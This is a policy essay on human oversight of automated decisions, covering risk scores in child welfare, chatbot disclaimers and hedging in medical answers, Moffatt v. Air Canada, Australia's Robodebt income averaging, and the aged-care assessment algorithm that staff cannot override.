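A trial in another Colorado county has shown that withholding scores is practical. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which of 4,681 cases would come with a similar score. Teams of about five workers discussed each family and could ignore the score, and high scores set no default decision. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions when it was available. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them to think about what had changed in a family, and not just about its history.

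This is much stronger evidence than the Allegheny fault, because who got a score was decided at random and the hospitals' records didn't depend on the agency's judgement. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to calculate this because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide real cases.

Allegheny County still uses its tool, which the county's Department of Human Services describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as designed "to support, not replace, professional judgment". According to the department (2024), the current version estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, so the studies of the fault concern an earlier model.

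The tool has also come under scrutiny from the US Justice Department over concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities, the Associated Press reported in January 2023. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, had filed a complaint for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care (Associated Press, 2023). The department does not appear to have published any conclusion. A screener might realise that a particular father's score is too high, but could not tell without the county's pooled records whether the tool overstates the risk for disabled parents in general.

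## Warnings on chatbot answers

When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, they are the only person reviewing the answer. They often know little about the subject and will usually be the one who suffers if the answer is wrong. By contrast, a call screener who doubts a risk score can open the family's file, and a patient who receives an AI-drafted message has a doctor who was supposed to read it.

Companies have four main ways to remind users that an answer isn't final:

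| Form | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice under the chat box | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Some answers are wrong |
| Disclaimer inside the answer | "I am not qualified to give medical advice" | Answers on this subject need care |
| Uncertainty about one claim | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | This claim may be wrong |
| Link to a source | A hospital's page on rashes | Where to check |

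A fixed notice is identical on every answer, so it can't help anyone pick out the wrong ones. The "investigative lead" label on a face recognition match has the same weakness. An expression of uncertainty can help readers spot wrong answers only if it appears mostly on those answers.

### How often answers include a disclaimer

Disclaimers in medical answers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people often search for online and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to a range of models, the oldest from 2022, and checked the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

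For the written questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model included a disclaimer, compared with 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

The paper reports that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second number doesn't fit its own results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on 3.1% of skin images, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 68.8% of chest X-rays and on more than a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. The same method gives about 20% for 2023, close to the published figure. The rate for images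 therefore seems to have halved, and nearly all of the remaining disclaimers came from Gemini.

The researchers also defined disclaimers narrowly, excluding advice to see a doctor because it doesn't describe the model's limits. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) did count such advice. In July 2025, the study put 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier test, recommended a consultation outright or urgently in 89% of its answers.

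These results are compatible. The models had mostly stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but they still sent people to doctors, which is arguably more useful because it gives the reader something to do. It is less useful if it happens every time. A doctor and a psychologist had judged that about a third of the questions could wait or needed only self-care, and three of the four models recommended a professional for most of those too. The models did use more urgent language for more urgent cases, so a reader who noticed the difference between "see your GP" and "go to the emergency department" would have learned something. (Another model did the rating, and its agreement with doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.)

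Newer models have come out since both tests and may behave differently. Both tests also used the interface for software developers, which does not show the notice that ordinary users see under the chat box.

Search engines now give AI answers to people who never chose to consult a chatbot. Google places its AI Overviews above the ordinary search results, and has said that they will prompt people to consult an expert or double-check a summary when they should. The Guardian found no such disclaimer when users first saw medical advice (Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). Both statements could be true if the warning comes later, but then only people who keep reading would see it. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the newspaper that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people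 to engage more critically. Several experiments have tested whether disclaimers have this effect.

### Doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. It separates three responses that researchers often conflate. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may or may not expose the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. A warning can succeed in changing one of these responses and fail to change another.

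If researchers record only people's final decisions, they can't tell where a warning stopped working. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could lead her to doubt the answer and search the airline's website, but it wouldn't help her find the right page, and she might book the ticket anyway. Someone else might reject a correct answer without checking it, just because it came from a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they examined measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly.

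Of the remedies reviewed, general warnings are among the easiest for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one cited experiment, researchers discredited AI as a source of information before participants read AI-generated misinformation. This made participants more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims.

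Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Half of the students saw the notice prominently beside this explanation. These students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others.

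The paper's title overstates what this result can support. The researchers wrote every case so that both diagnoses were plausible, so ChatGPT never gave clearly wrong advice for students to catch. The students were also reluctant to take the advice with or without a warning. They moved towards it about half as much as people typically do in experiments on advice, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance. The estimate is also imprecise. The warning could have halved the odds of switching diagnosis or more than doubled them. It may have made students more sceptical. Among students who kept their own diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

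An older experiment had results more favorable to disclaimers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people in the United States to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

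One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, the researchers highlighted words about which the model had been uncertain. A fourth got an argument that implied an answer without stating it. When the advice on a logic question differed from a participant's first answer, the groups responded as follows:

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
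|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but apparently also made them reject more correct advice. Only the disclaimer seemed to make people better at both rejecting wrong advice and following correct advice. People shown plain advice were 1.17 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, and with the disclaimer this rose to 1.62 times.

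This is the best result for a general disclaimer in any of these experiments, but it is fragile. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the improvement was barely statistically significant. It did not appear in the jar task, and the disclaimer did not significantly change how many logic questions people finally got right. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could follow the instruction to verify. If the disclaimer worked, it did so by making people reconsider their own reasoning, which is possible with a logic puzzle but much harder when the question is whether two medicines are safe together.

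### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond much more strongly to uncertainty about a particular answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would rely on a model's answer to a trivia question, instead of looking it up, depending on how the answer began:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
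| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A few words make these large differences, so the wording helps only if it matches the model's actual accuracy. A false "I am certain" would stop nearly everyone from looking up the answer.

Another experiment from 2024, also in Blanchard and colleagues' review, tested such phrases on medical questions. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could search the web freely. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. People without the AI got 74.2% of the questions right, while people who saw its answers with no expression of uncertainty got 63.9%. In a third group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and accuracy was 72.8%. An impersonal phrase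 such as "It's unclear, but" produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

The hedge had a cost, though. Within the "I'm not sure" group, people were right 52.0% of the time when the AI gave a hedged wrong answer and 43.6% when it gave an unhedged one, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If a share *p* of the hedged answers are wrong, hedging changes overall accuracy by

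$$8.4p - 3.0(1-p)$$

percentage points. This is positive only when *p* is above about 26%. If a chatbot added "I'm not sure" to answers that were right nine times in ten, its users would lose almost two points of accuracy. With the impersonal wording, more than 43% of the hedged answers would have to be wrong before hedging helped. The estimates behind these thresholds are rough, and a missed danger can matter far more than a needless search. Still, the calculation explains why a company can't solve the problem by hedging everything. It has to hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong, and leave the others alone.

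That depends on the model having a usable measure of its own reliability. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

Bo and colleagues' experiment used a cruder measure for its highlighting. A language model produces text in small pieces, each with a probability, and the researchers coloured the improbable pieces red or pink. But a low probability may only mean that several words would have fitted equally well, and a model can assign a high probability to a false date. The researchers did not tell participants how the highlighting worked. Participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting the highlighted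 advice than after making the right choice.

### Links that few people open

A link to a source seems to solve the chatbot user's main problem, which is having nothing to compare the answer with. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers, some right and some wrong. They varied whether the answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

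Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as a safeguard should. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, so a consistent explanation may remove one of the few clues non-experts can use.

However, participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) opened one or more links only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from seeing a credible source listed, since the experimenters had chosen accurate, high-quality pages. Trusting a listed source without opening it would be risky in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines in which answers frequently came with inaccurate sources or made claims that the sources did not support. A user who judges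 an answer by the name of the linked website would miss these problems.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend mostly on who they are. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button, and recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but there was no detectable difference in how often participants checked wrong and correct answers. Links from the chatbot accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

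Checking did not reliably help either. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict a correct final answer, whereas consulting another AI tool did. The result for websites is probably partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which ordinary search results were confusing or contradictory. One question was which investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India fund in 2025, when none had. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. A general warning that produced more of this doubt would have led participants to reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

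In the experiment, people also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more when it used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" than when its tone was neutral. A company could therefore undermine its own warning by giving its chatbot an enthusiastic tone.

People look at evidence much more often if they don't have to leave the page. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict. Each claim had two documents behind buttons on the same screen. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Written explanations reduced this checking. 83% of participants opened every document when they had only the AI's verdict and its certainty, compared with 55–57% when they also had an explanation.

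Even so, participants accepted the AI's verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4% when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had found the relevant documents, told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, and given them up to five minutes for each claim. Participants could only use the verdict or "do more research", so those who declined a wrong verdict had not necessarily found the mistake.

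### Whether companies should drop disclaimers

The strongest reason for fewer disclaimers is that models have improved. If a general warning makes people a little less willing to follow any answer, it does more harm and less good as wrong answers become rarer, just as hedging does. In Sharma and colleagues' image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers. The researchers regard this as a safety concern, but it could equally be reasonable, since more accurate models need less warning. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they removed the disclaimers for this reason or to make their products more pleasant to use.

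Habituation is another reason. Bo and colleagues note that people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded, and they expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, while a regular user of ChatGPT may see its notice thousands of times. Such repetition seems very likely to weaken the effect, although none of these experiments ran long enough to measure this.

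Chatbots that routinely advise people to see a doctor can also cause needless alarm. Someone with a minor complaint who follows the advice may lose a morning's work and take an appointment that somebody else needed. People who have learned that the advice is routine may ignore it when it matters.

The best argument for keeping some form of caution is that people using a model can be much less accurate than the model alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in written medical scenarios. Some had help from language models that are now outdated, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Real patients may also leave out something important or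 misread their own symptoms, as Pataranutaporn points out, and a better model can't fully make up for information it never receives.

But "I am not a doctor" doesn't correct for it either. A follow-up question might, or a sentence naming the symptoms that would make the advice wrong. The evidence favours this kind of specific help. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people caught more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. An airline could likewise warn customers that its chatbot often confuses the refund rules for different fares, and show the relevant rule beside the answer.

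A short fixed notice is probably worth keeping, because it takes almost no effort and some users are new. Routine disclaimers inside answers are harder to defend unless companies use them selectively. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they also propose matching it to the seriousness of the question, which is a much better idea. For written questions, the models they tested did not come close to doing this. Across all years, the models gave disclaimers in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms but in only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines, where a mistake could kill someone within hours.

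An organisation that advertises its chatbot as reliable gives people a reason to discount its warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point to the US Federal Trade Commission's Operation AI Comply, a series of cases that began in 2024 against companies that had allegedly deceived people about what their AI could do. They also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, so the users who most need a warning may also be the most impressed by the advertising.

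### Moffatt v. Air Canada

If warnings protect users so unevenly, it matters who is liable when an answer is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered this question after the airline's website chatbot gave a passenger misleading information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

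Although the correct page was available, it was unrealistic to expect the customer to check it. The experiments on links show that most people don't open the sources in front of them, and a customer who has just received a clear answer from the airline has little reason to look for a different one. The airline, however, wrote the fare rules and could have tested the chatbot against them before any customer used it.

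The ruling does not settle how far a disclaimer can protect a company. It came from a tribunal for small disputes, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Claiming that the chatbot was separate, or having a page with the correct information, is also not the same as placing a prominent warning beside the answer. A company that had displayed such a warning might argue that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection would be limited, which seems right for a service that a company offers so that customers will rely on it.

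Courts have been much less forgiving of users who are professionals. In several countries, they have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases invented by AI, and held the lawyers responsible for failing to check. One public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Lawyers have the training, the means and a duty to look up the cases they cite, whereas Air Canada's passenger had only what the airline said in two parts of its own website.

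## Australian benefit decisions calculated by machine

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government made hundreds of thousands of people prove that they did not owe it money. This put them in a harder position than the Air Canada passenger, who had to show that the airline had misled him. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, software compared tax records with the earnings that people on benefits had declared, and turned many of the differences into debts. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that it was "not technically an AI system". But the output of any kind of software can become final by default, and Robodebt is an unusually well-documented example.

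### How averaging invented income

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, so that somebody who loses a job gets help while out of work. Tax records show only the total an employer reports for a period, and the employer could give the whole financial year as the period even if the employee worked for only part of it. Robodebt's software divided the total equally among the fortnights in that period.

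Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She declares all this correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which is also correct. The software calculates her fortnightly income as

$$\frac{13\times 2{,}000+13\times 0}{26}=1{,}000$$

dollars, and so credits her with $13,000 that she never earned while on benefits. To see what this could cost her, assume that she may earn $100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. (These rates are invented.) An income of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by $450 a fortnight, so she would appear to owe $5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, that becomes $6,435. She actually owes nothing.

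Averaging can also err in a person's favour. Under the same invented rates, someone on benefits who earned $200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $50 every second fortnight, but if her earnings were averaged to $100 a fortnight, she would lose nothing. The size and direction of the error depended on when people worked. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to have steady earnings across a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year.

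### From a request to a debt

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that the Department of Human Services investigated roughly the 20,000 riskiest (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*). The department treated a discrepancy as a reason to look further. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, most of them without a compliance officer.

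A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how this worked. Its overview, available in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lets us follow the woman in the example through the process.

First, the department would have sent her a letter with her employer's figure, asking her to confirm or correct it online. The wording ("You need to tell us") implied that she had to answer, although the department had not invoked any legal power to demand it. She would have had 21 days to reply, which the Ombudsman considered not "reasonable or fair" given how hard it can be to find old pay records, according to YourLifeChoices' *Ombudsman slams robo-debt scheme*. If she had left the benefits system, the letter would have gone to the postal address or online account the department still had for her. Staff had used "behavioural insights" in deciding to leave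 the compliance team's phone number out of the letter, to make people respond online.

If she didn't reply, she got a reminder. Since August 2016 the department had told people in its first letter that a "reasonable excuse" could spare them the 10% penalty, but it left this out of the reminder and the debt notice (Ombudsman's report, extracted in North Coast Voices, 2017).

If she still didn't reply, the software averaged her income. Replying might not have helped. If she truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000, the software averaged that too, and nobody had warned her that it would. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. If 60% had again failed to respond, at least 16% must have responded and still had their income averaged.

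The department then sent her a debt notice that didn't explain how it had calculated the amount. If she was still on benefits, the department deducted repayments from them. If she wasn't, she had to agree to a repayment plan, and if she didn't respond to that either, the department could send debt collectors and take her tax refund. The Royal Commission notes that many people first heard of their debts from a collector.

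No official had to look at the evidence and conclude that she owed the money. The department had asked her a question, and when she did not reply by the deadline, it treated her silence as confirmation of the calculation.

### Who had to prove what

Removing the compliance officers left benefit recipients to establish the facts themselves. The Ombudsman, quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), said the project "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual. The department stopped using its legal powers to get information from employers. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

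In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Terry Carney gives this reversal of the burden of proof as one reason the scheme was unlawful. Another is the use of average income in place of actual income.

In 2017 the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the woman's $5,850 debt would be accurate, since the department had only her annual earnings and no reply. Glenn reported that in about 20% of cases the department raised no debt after contact with the person, a similar share to that under the manual process. People who never received the letter had no such contact, so the department had no comparable way to find out which of them owed nothing.

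Sun summarises the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". In the automated phase, the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But having a human in the loop isn't sufficient, because an official who has to follow the averaging rule will make the same mistake as the software. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person didn't respond. The older process was better because its officers had to find out what someone had earned and could make an employer tell them.

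People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because the tribunal accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then corrected the individual case but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people couldn't easily learn from them. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling on averaging. In November 2019, in the settlement of another case, Amato, the court finally declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government's own lawyers had first raised doubts about averaging in 2014.

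### Compensation and unfinished reform

Carney puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and altogether repaid or cancelled $1.751 billion. A further settlement in September 2025 cost $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. This brought the total to $2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

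The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also recommended having a body audit these systems and giving people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency tries to recover it. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response* (2023).

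In April 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that "nothing has changed" on the legal framework or the auditing body, although a public consultation had ended more than a year earlier. Australians therefore still had no general right to human review like those in Europe and Britain. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman has since found another automated benefits process unlawful, one that cancelled jobseekers' payments.

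Carney is more positive about some of the changes, and concludes that people again have adequate ways to correct individual mistakes. But he thinks there is still no way to prevent or repair errors that affect everyone in a system. Robodebt's history supports this distinction, since tribunal members had been correcting individual debts while the scheme continued. The government's newer assessment tool for aged care, however, makes it difficult to correct even individual mistakes.

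### Aged care levels that staff must accept

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older Australians stay in their own homes. A trained assessor records a person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and software assigns one of eight funding levels. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the health department said it was not aware of any AI in these assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the software a "rules-based algorithm".

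According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the software considers what the person can do, how well they are already getting the help they need, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. Published rules cover the first two. The third uses regression equations, a type of statistical formula, which the rules do not specify, so even an expert couldn't work out every result from the rules.

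HelloCare (2025) reported that official guidance in May 2025 still let assessors adjust a result. The department's manual, issued the day before Support at Home began, removed that power for ongoing home support. If the software produces level 5, for example, the assessor must accept it. Assessors may override the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The software still has an override function, which prompts users for a reason, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessors' employers.

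Formally, a person called an assessment delegate still makes each funding decision. But the department says the law does not let the delegate approve any level of ongoing support other than the one the software calculates. The software's output is therefore final in practice, and the delegate's approval adds very little protection.

At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't overrule the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* summarises the answer as "to run the algorithm". The hearing also established that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, about a year before it issued guidance that still included it.

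### The argument for consistency

The department's main reason, which is a serious one, is that people with similar needs should get the same funding. If assessors can change a level, two people with the same difficulties may get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor or a family that argued better. Funding is also limited, and assessors who have just met a frail person may find it easier to raise a level than to lower one. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on" assessors.

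The experiments with doctors also showed that human corrections can make an accurate system worse. Whether that would happen here depends on how often the tool is wrong, and there is no public estimate. The Ombudsman investigated the tool in 2026 but did not test its clinical results or establish how many people it had misclassified, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The tool's consistency is not evidence that it is accurate, since Robodebt also treated everyone with the same annual earnings alike and still got debts wrong.

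The department defends the algorithm by pointing to the 22,000 assessments it collected in a 2023 trial. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data for the department, called it "prudent" to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding directly. They took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said their review did not cover whether the system was good enough to remove that person. The department has since used more than 200,000 further assessments to revise the algorithm, which may have made it more accurate, but a larger sample still doesn't show what happens to people whose needs the questions fail to capture.

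The department told staff that assessors could not override a result for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests within the tool. Taylor Fry had found that assessors very rarely used the tool's cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, during the first half of the trial. The department noticed and urged assessors to use them. Even so, the trial provided less evidence about these tests than its 22,000 assessments suggest.

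### Changing the answers but not the result

Chaney's article went further than the complaint about assessors. She wrote that a departmental reviewer, and even the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. Official papers and news reports give the following picture for ongoing home support:

| Person | What they may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
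| Assessor | Enter and amend the answers | Must accept the level |
| Assessment delegate | Approve the level, or request correction of an error within 42 days | Cannot approve a different level |
| Older person | Request a review within 28 days of the notice | Must apply in writing |
| Reviewer or tribunal | Order a new assessment, according to Chaney | Cannot choose a level, according to Chaney |

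The department's papers confirm that people can ask for a review but do not make clear what a reviewer may replace the original decision with. If Chaney is right, a successful review can at most lead to another assessment.

A new assessment helps if the first one contained a mistake, such as a failure to record that someone falls at night, but not if every answer is right and the formula gives too little weight to the falls. A new assessment may also take time. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

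In 2026 the department made it easier to correct the answers before the delegate's approval, through a process announced in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *What's new My Aged Care and Government Provider Management System (GPMS) changes* (2026). Assessors can reopen and amend an assessment, but still can't overrule the result. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a "workaround". An assessor who thinks the answers are right but the level is wrong also has an incentive to change a true answer, because that is the only way to help. If assessors did this often, the department would lose the reliable data it needs to improve the algorithm. Allowing them to override the result with a written reason would leave the answers intact and show the department where the algorithm might be failing.

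Pressure to restore the override has grown. Senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore it, which HelloCare (2026) described in June. Campaigners say in the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. In October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the Robodebt recommendations. The Ombudsman also urged a change in the law to let delegates replace a clinically inappropriate result. In November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

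The government has only partly changed course. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has ordered an independent review of the tool, due in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation of a general override. Nobody can know how exceptional a case will have to be until the new route opens. A government can restrict overrides without banning them, as Allegheny County did by requiring call screeners to get a supervisor's approval to overrule a high score.

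The National Disability Insurance Scheme is also moving towards software that generates a person's budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Chaney says the agency plans to let nobody override the software. The agency could still test that plan before it affects anyone's support, for instance by having planners record the budget they would have chosen and investigating the largest differences from the software's budgets.

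### What a provisional notice needs

People can contest a decision only if the notice gives them enough information to do so. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* observes that Robodebt's letters gave no basis for the debts, so people could not tell whether the debts were wrong. The table compares the information in the 2016 letters with what the department could have told the woman in the earlier example.

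| Part of the notice | Robodebt in 2016 | A provisional version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The employer's total and the dates it gave | "Your employer reported $26,000 for the year to June." |
| Uncertainty | No warning about averaging | "We don't know which fortnights you earned this in." |
| How to answer | Online within 21 days, with no compliance phone number | Online, by phone or in person, with more time on request |
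| Who reads the answer | In most cases, only software | An officer who can ask the employer and cancel the review |
| Silence | An averaged debt, usually with a penalty | "We will not raise a debt or penalty just because you don't reply." |

The sentence about uncertainty might have prevented the most damage, because she would have known from it which fact to supply. A general warning that the figures "may be wrong" would not have helped her identify it, since the $26,000 was right.

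The last row is the hardest for a government to accept. If people face no penalty for not replying, some who were overpaid will ignore the letter. The department would then have to ask their employers, as it did before Robodebt, and could raise a debt if the answers supported one. That takes staff time, and the predicted savings depended on avoiding it. But silence is poor evidence of a debt, because it counts against someone only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. Anyone who has moved house may stay silent whether or not they owe money.

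In early 2017 the department improved its letters and took steps to make sure people received them, including sending them by registered post. Better letters could not fix a bad rule, and the department went on averaging incomes for more than two years. The promise about silence matters more than the other improvements because the department could not have kept it without changing how it raised debts.

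An aged care notice would need different details. As long as people can change only the answers, they need to see those answers and know which ones kept their level from being higher. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce a result. An 85-year-old with 28 days to write a letter is much less likely to be able to do so. She can also lose care by not responding, because the new level stands if she doesn't object. Some people have been assessed at a lower level than the support they already had. For them, the equivalent of a promise not to penalise silence would be to continue that support until somebody has spoken to them about the change.

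## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

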